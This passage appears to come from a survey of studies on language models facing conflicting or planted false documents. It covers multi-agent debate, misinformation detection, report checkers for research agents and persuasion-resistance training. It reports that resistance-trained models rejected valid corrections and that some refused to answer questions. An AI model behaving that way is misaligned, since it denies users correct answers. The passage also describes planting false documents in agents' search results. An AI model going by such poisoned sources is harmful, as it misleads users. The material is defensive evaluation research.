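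GPT-3.5 got 36.8% right with no documents, and it did worse than that when 35% of the documents were altered, even with the classifier's help. The classifier may also have learned to spot the mismatches left by swapping a name, which a well-written false passage doesn't have. Hong and colleagues knew that such edits are unrealistic, and they had GPT-4 write a second set of contradictory documents, which proved a difficult test.

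### One reader per document

A model that sees all its passages at once can be swayed by how many support each answer. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, avoid this by giving every document to a separate copy of the model. Their method, MADAM-RAG, works as follows:

1. Each copy, or agent, answers the question from its own document alone.
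2. An aggregator, which is another call to the model, reads all the answers and writes a summary with reasons.
3. Each agent reads the summary and keeps or revises its answer.
4. The debate stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds. The aggregator's last summary is the final answer.

In one example, someone asks when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third has a false date of 1998. A good answer gives both real dates with an explanation and leaves out 1998. Majority voting can't do this, because the professor appears in only one document.

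Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 such questions. Each question has an average of 5.53 documents and 2.2 valid answers, and some also have irrelevant or false documents. A reply counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. They also used FaithEval, in which each question has one right answer and some documents contain subtle errors. The table shows the percentage of correct replies.

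| Model and questions | No documents | All documents in one prompt | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, FaithEval | 26.7 | 27.3 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, FaithEval | 26.4 | 38.5 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, FaithEval | 31.0 | 21.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, RAMDocs | 5.8 | 32.6 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, RAMDocs | 4.2 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, RAMDocs | 2.5 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

Reading the documents separately helped a great deal on FaithEval, where GPT-4o-mini had done better with no documents than with all of them in one prompt. The gains on RAMDocs were much smaller. On FaithEval, the aggregator added 19 points to Llama's score, while the extra rounds of debate added only 5.3.

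Reading documents separately doesn't fully remove the influence of numbers, because the aggregator's input still shows how many agents support each answer. In another test, Wang and colleagues added up to three false documents to questions that had two valid answers with one document each. Scores dropped by 46% for the single prompt and for Astute RAG, an earlier method that groups documents by whether they agree. MADAM-RAG scored higher at every number of false documents, but its scores also fell. It can also need about 20 calls to the model instead of one when there are five or six documents and three rounds.

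The false documents in RAMDocs were again edits of real ones. An agent with such a document may find it hard to defend its answer, whereas a fabricated passage with an invented explanation would give it plenty of material for a defense.

*X-MADAM-RAG* (2026), which adapts the method to conflicts between Chinese and English documents, shows how tests of this kind can mislead. The pipeline extracts an answer from each document, repairs faulty extractions against the visible text, groups matching answers by fixed rules and then combines them. It beat single prompts on the benchmark built for it, but a simple rule-based program got a perfect score, so the documents must have followed a template. When the researchers rewrote the documents in more natural language, the pipeline did worse than the single prompts. It still got a perfect score when given the correct extractions, so the failure came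 from reading the documents, not from combining the answers.

### Checking the passage or the report

Another approach is to ask the model directly whether a passage is false, as Peng and colleagues did with their MisBench passages. GPT-4o recognized 91.4% of passages as misinformation when they contradicted a single fact that it had stored correctly, and 88.2% when it didn't know the fact. Peng and colleagues conclude that models can detect inconsistencies in a text without knowing the subject.

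The score counts only false passages, which is a serious weakness because a model that called every text misinformation would score 100%. The results for the Qwen2.5 family suggest that something like this happened. On facts that the models knew, the version with 3 billion weights caught 73.5% of false passages, the one with 7 billion caught 14.2% and the one with 72 billion caught 57.2%. The smallest model probably scored highest because it was more inclined to call passages false, not because it was the best judge.

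The remedy *Reconstruct to Discriminate* identifies the main subject of a passage, assembles a text about it from an outside source, and uses that text to help the model judge the passage. The method raised the detection rate for false passages by 6.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 20.6% for Gemma2-9B. Comparing a claim with an outside source is sensible if the source covers the subject, but without results on true passages, some of the gain could come from the model labelling more passages false, including true ones.

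Zhu and colleagues tested two safeguards for research agents, one applied before the research and one after. The first adds an instruction to the user's request to treat findings as unverified and to base conclusions only on a primary source or on independent sources "that do not appear to repeat the same unsupported claim". The second uses another agent, running on the same model, to check the finished report. This agent picks out the important claims and searches for evidence on each. It keeps the claims that have support, corrects those that the evidence contradicts, and qualifies or removes the rest.

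They tried both on DeerFlow with three models, planting up to three false documents per task. The table shows how often reports endorsed the false conclusion.

| Defense | Best result among the three models | Intern-S1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% |
| Verification prompt | 37% | 57% |
| Report checker | 20% | 58% |
| Both | 15% | 62% |

Using both defenses worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, but for Intern-S1-Pro it worked slightly worse than using either alone. A likely reason is that the checker used the same search results as the original agent, including the planted documents. It could look up a false claim, find the planted document that the claim came from, and mark the claim as supported.

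These figures cover only false conclusions, not the true findings that the checker removed for lack of support, so a checker that deleted half of every report would do well on them.

### The cost of resistance

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, measured both sides. They had two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, debate trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the models wrote several alternative replies. Some argued by logic, emotion or credibility, and others followed an instruction to be accepting or resistant. The result was a tree of possible conversations, in which every reply received a score:

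score of a reply = 1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0, plus the scores of all the replies that follow directly from it

Each reply's score includes the scores of later replies, so a reply scores higher if it leads the conversation to the right answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then paired alternative replies that gave different answers and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring one. They trained one version only on examples of resisting a wrong answer, another only on examples of accepting a right one, and a third on an equal mix.

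They tested all the versions on conversations in which half the challenges were wrong and half were right. The table shows how often the models ended up with the correct answer.

| Model | Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Both | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
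| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only for resistance made all three models far worse at accepting corrections, and worse on average than no training. Training on examples of both resistance and acceptance made the two Llama models better at both, so a model can become more resistant without getting worse at accepting corrections. Mistral-7B, however, became somewhat less likely to accept them.

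A test with only false claims would have hidden the resistance-trained model's tendency to reject corrections. On Farm, the dataset of persuasive misinformation, the untrained Llama-3.1-70B adopted the false claim 60.8% of the time. Balanced training cut that to 22.7% and resistance training to 15.1%, so the resistance-trained model looked like the best of the three, even though it accepted just 13.7% of corrections. In another test, the researchers only asked "Are you sure?" after each answer. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the balanced model's stayed at about 73%. The resistance-trained model's accuracy was also stable, but at about 44%, because some training runs had produced a model that refused to answer questions.

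Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what determined whether the balanced version of Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its choice about 96% of the time, while how confident each speaker sounded had no significant effect. So the model had learned to pick whichever answer it already rated as more probable. This works for trivia it partly learned in training, but it would not help with Schuster and colleagues' invented birthdays or Zhu and colleagues' invented software feature, where only the quality of the evidence could help.

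Claude Opus 5 showed a similar cost in Bronder's small tests, where labeling a record "unchecked" reduced right answers but not wrong ones.

### What a two-sided test must measure

A test should at least report separately how often a model keeps a right answer when shown a false passage and how often it corrects a wrong answer when shown a true one. A model that never changes its answer scores 100% and 0%, and one that always adopts the passage's answer scores 0% and 100%. Reporting only the average would hide this difference, since both models average 50%.

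Which balance is best depends on how often the passages are right. Let *f* be the share of conflicts in which the passage is right and the model wrong, and suppose that the model is right in the rest. Then:

correct answers = (1 − f) × rate of keeping right answers + f × rate of accepting corrections

Applied to Mistral-7B's results above, the formula gives a different winner at different values of *f*.

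| Passage is right in | No training | Resist only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of conflicts | 33.3% | 56.2% | 54.2% |
| 50% of conflicts | 45.4% | 43.5% | 56.1% |
| 80% of conflicts | 57.5% | 30.9% | 58.0% |
| 90% of conflicts | 61.6% | 26.6% | 58.6% |

In ordinary retrieval, *f* is probably well above half, since people add retrieval to supply facts the model lacks or has wrong. It could be far lower on a topic where propaganda fills the search results. The same assistant may be used in both situations in one day, so no fixed level of resistance to retrieved passages will suit it.

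A model that weighs passages by their evidence would have to respond to changes in that evidence, which a test can check by varying the evidence while keeping the claim and the model's stored answer the same. For example, a model might be given a claim supported by one passage, then by three copies of it, then by three independent reports. It should be no more likely to adopt the claim after the copies than after the single passage, but more likely after the independent reports, whether the claim is true or false. The test also needs questions on which the model has no stored answer, because otherwise the model could pass by relying on what it already treats as plausible. The test should count "uncertain" replies separately, since they are often the right response to weak evidence and a poor one to strong evidence.

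Adopting a false claim isn't always a failure under such a test, because even a fair reader will sometimes accept one that several independent reports support.
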